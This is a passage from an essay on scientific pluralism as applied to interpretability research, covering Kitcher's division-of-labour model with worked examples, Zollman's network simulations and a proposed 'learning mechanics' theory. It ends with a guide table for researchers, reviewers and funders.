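Another experiment gave eight agents information about gas and eight others information about mass. The true values always matched the oxygen theory. When pluralists shared only their estimates, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how much they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

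The last experiment had 24 pluralist agents. After the change in mass, four still saw everything clearly, while the other twenty received only weak evidence about gas and mass. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory within the 600 rounds only if agents shared their support for theories. They switched soonest when agents also shared their estimates. When agents shared only estimates, the twenty made slightly better predictions but moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than when agents shared nothing.

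A paper that reports a lower reconstruction error mostly gives an estimate within a framework. Readers may learn how to build a better autoencoder but not whether the researchers still think autoencoders are the right approach. The simulation gives researchers a reason to state that judgement and the evidence for it.

It gives much weaker support to pluralism itself. Monists appeared in only one of the three main experiments, where the researchers compared how far apart the two groups' predictions were. Monists don't switch theories because the design gives them none to switch between, whereas a Kuhnian scientist who works within one paradigm can notice that it is failing and adopt another.

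Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the value of keeping an unpopular theory alive, because both theories remained available throughout. The agents couldn't invent theories or choose experiments. They also agreed on what every quantity meant, so the simulation leaves out the confusion over words such as "feature" that makes real frameworks hard to compare. The researchers say their results don't conclusively establish that pluralism improves discovery.

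### Dividing researchers between programmes

A field can benefit from a second programme even if everyone agrees that it is less promising. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that in 1787 the evidence supports phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, until an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news spreads. Each chemist has responded rationally to the evidence, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because it never divides its effort between the two theories.

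His model shows how a community could do better. Suppose 60 interpretability researchers can work on programme A or programme B, and at most one of the programmes can succeed. If n researchers work on A, the chances of success are:

A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(60 − n)/20))

where e is about 2.718. Each chance rises quickly with the first few researchers and then levels off, at 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Because both can't succeed, the chance that the field succeeds is the sum of the two.

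If all 60 work on A, the chance is 0.57. The sixtieth researcher contributes only 0.0015 of this, because 59 others are already there. As the first person on B, she would add 0.0146, nearly ten times as much. It is therefore worth moving people to B until one more researcher would add the same amount to either programme:

0.6 × e^(−n/20) = 0.3 × e^(−(60 − n)/20)

Taking logarithms gives n = 30 + 10 ln 2, or about 37. With 37 researchers on A and 23 on B, the field's chance of success is 0.71.

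The funder's estimates might be wrong. The last three column headings in the table below show the highest chances that A and B could reach.

| Researchers on A and B | As estimated: 0.6 and 0.3 | Reversed: 0.3 and 0.6 | B nearly hopeless: 0.6 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 48 and 12 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 37 and 23 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

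If the funder has mixed up the two programmes' prospects, putting everyone on A halves the chance of success, while the 37–23 split lowers it by only 0.05. If B is nearly hopeless, the split does slightly worse than putting everyone on A. In this example, putting everyone on A is best only if A is at least about twenty times as promising as B.

The result also depends on how quickly a programme approaches its limit as people join. If we replace 20 by 100 in both formulas, each programme needs many more people to get close, and putting everyone on A gives 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the 37–23 split. Kitcher also considers programmes that make little progress until they have a critical mass of workers. A lone researcher who switches to such a programme achieves almost nothing, but the head of a laboratory can bring a whole team.

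The two programmes could also both succeed, since features and weights could each lead to good explanations. If their successes were independent, the 37–23 split would give a 0.61 chance of at least one success, which is still better than 0.57, but by much less.

The laboratories in Kitcher's model don't need a central planner to divide the work. Suppose a prize goes to a random member of the successful programme. With all 60 researchers on A, each has just under a 1 per cent chance of winning, while somebody who moves to B has about a 1.5 per cent chance. Researchers competing for the prize would keep moving until 48 were on A and 12 on B. This gives the field a 0.68 chance of success, which is higher than if everyone chose the best-supported theory.

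Kitcher's model assumes that scientists know how many people work on each programme and how this affects its chances of success. Michael Weisberg writes in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon found qualitatively different behaviour after slightly weakening two key assumptions. They proposed a model in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches, but Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, dispute that it shows any epistemic reason to divide the work. A funder should therefore ask, as Kitcher does, what one more researcher would add, but be suspicious of any exact split.

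### How long to keep rivals

Diversity is useful only while researchers can still learn from it. In 1954, a doctor named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria couldn't live there. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers. More people should have kept testing the bacterial theory after 1954, but today there is little reason to pay a team to defend the acid theory.

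The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in models published in 2007 and 2010. For example, doctors might be choosing between an old drug that works in 50 per cent of patients and a new one that, unknown to them, works in 50.1 per cent. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If an unlucky series of results convinces all the doctors that the new drug is worse, they stop prescribing it and never discover the mistake.

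In Zollman's 2010 model of doctors choosing between drugs, one unlucky series of results can mislead the whole group if every doctor sees every result. Doctors who sit in a ring and hear only from their neighbours take longer to agree but more often choose the better drug. Strong initial beliefs can also keep a group from agreeing too soon, but doctors with both strong beliefs and few connections may never agree. Zollman concluded that a group should aim for temporary diversity.

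*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with success rates for the better option of up to 70 per cent, groups of 4 to 100 and batches of up to 6,000 trials. Limited communication helped only when the group was small, each batch contained little data and the two options were almost equally good; otherwise it slowed the group down.

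Some comparisons in interpretability are that difficult, such as those between similar autoencoders whose scores vary more with the random seed than with the design. But in the model, larger batches also make misleading chance results less likely. A funder can therefore pay for more seeds and more test models instead of discouraging researchers from talking to each other. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise find that reducing connections between researchers is only one of several ways to keep them from agreeing too soon.

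Google DeepMind's decision to give autoencoders lower priority was a reasonable choice for one team. If every laboratory had done the same, nobody would have been left to notice a mistake in the evidence behind that decision. A funder who keeps a smaller team on autoencoders should also decide which result would end that support, so that it doesn't continue indefinitely.

### A theory beneath interpretability

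Simon and colleagues propose a different way to avoid choosing between rival frameworks. They argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict overall properties of training and of the trained network from the architecture, the data and the training rule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and write that they don't want to replace existing work on how mechanisms develop.

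The theory already has some practical uses. Researchers usually have to search for a good learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each training step. With the right scaling, they can find a good rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one.

For interpretability, Simon and colleagues hope to test four common assumptions:

- **Linear representation:** features correspond to directions in activation space.
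- **Locality:** researchers can find a feature or circuit in a particular part of the network.
- **Sparsity:** each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- **Compositionality:** complicated computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

"Toy Models of Superposition" linked the way a network stores features to how often those features appear. A broader theory might predict superposition in a language model from its training data. Researchers could then know, before training an autoencoder, whether the autoencoder's assumptions were likely to hold. If the assumptions failed, the theory would help researchers replace autoencoders.

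Interpretability research and theory can inform each other. For example, interpretability researchers discovered induction heads and the use of Fourier transforms in modular addition, and theorists have since tried to explain why networks learn them.

But nobody should fund interpretability on the assumption that the theory will arrive soon. Its main solvable models are much simpler than language models, and Simon and colleagues expect closing that gap to take considerable time. They also list formally defining features as an open problem, so their theory can't yet supply the definition that autoencoder research lacks. They concede that the theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so even with a perfect account of training, an auditor might not be able to tell that a certain direction represents women's chess clubs.

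### When common mathematics ends a disagreement

In 2022 work cited by Madsen and colleagues, Han and colleagues tried to unify many importance measures by treating them as ways of fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour around an input. The measures differ partly in how wide an area around the input they consider, and no single measure is best for every area.

In the lender's model, an applicant with four credit cards has a 60 per cent chance of approval. Her chance would be 20 per cent with no cards and 50 per cent with five. One measure compares her with someone who has no cards, which gives an average gain of 10 points per card. Another measures the change near four cards, which gives a loss of 10 points per card. Both are average slopes, calculated over different ranges.

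This common description removes the apparent contradiction, but two experts could agree about both slopes and still argue over which is the real reason for the lender's decision. They would then have the same disagreement, expressed as a choice of range.

When researchers describe rival frameworks in a common language, the result of a comparison can depend on choices they make. In compositional interpretability, it can depend on how many bits they assign to each part of a diagram, and in causal abstraction, it can depend on which maps they allow. Simon and colleagues mention a related problem with evidence that large models come to represent the world in similar ways, because the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

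A reviewer can check whether the settings that a common formalism leaves open correspond to the original dispute. If supporters of features and supporters of weights can each choose settings that favor their own unit, the formalism hasn't settled anything. If researchers instead fix the settings for independent reasons and derive a result that one side had denied, they have settled part of the dispute. A formalism may also predict the effect of an intervention that neither side had considered, which is a good reason to combine the frameworks.

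### A guide for researchers, reviewers and funders

A researcher and a funder can agree on the prospects of two programmes and still have good reason to choose differently. Suppose 50 of the researchers in Kitcher's model now work on A and 10 on B. A new researcher who mainly wants to have worked on the successful programme should join A, which would then have a 55 per cent chance of success, whereas B would have a 13 per cent chance if she joined it. If she wants the prize, B is slightly better, because she would share the credit with far fewer people.

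A funder with money for five more researchers should support B if she wants the field as a whole to succeed. They would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.04 on B, but only by 0.01 on A. She may have to offer longer contracts, since researchers who join B take a greater personal risk. She should also plan ahead, because moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice. Viola (2015) makes this point in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* and therefore stresses training and recruitment.

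A reviewer should judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and let funders decide how to balance support across programmes. How promising a programme is doesn't determine whether a particular paper on it is sound.

| Situation | Researcher | Reviewer | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frameworks answer different questions | Choose the one that fits the question | Don't require one to beat the other | Fund each for its own use |
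| They conflict and the evidence is undecided | Work where your skills add most, and say which framework you think is right | Ask for a result on which they would disagree | Support both, pay for the deciding test and set a date to review the split |
| One does better on both the old and the new problems | Switch, unless you have a specific reason to expect the other to recover | Ask anyone who defends the other to address its failures | Move most of the money, and keep a small team only if it has a prediction left to test |
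| One wins on some problems and loses on others | Use each where it works, and study why it fails elsewhere | Reject claims that go beyond the problems tested | Keep both, and fund work on the problems that neither solves |
| Someone proposes a common theory | Derive a prediction that neither framework made | Check whether the old dispute has become a choice of settings | Pay for a first test before merging the programmes |
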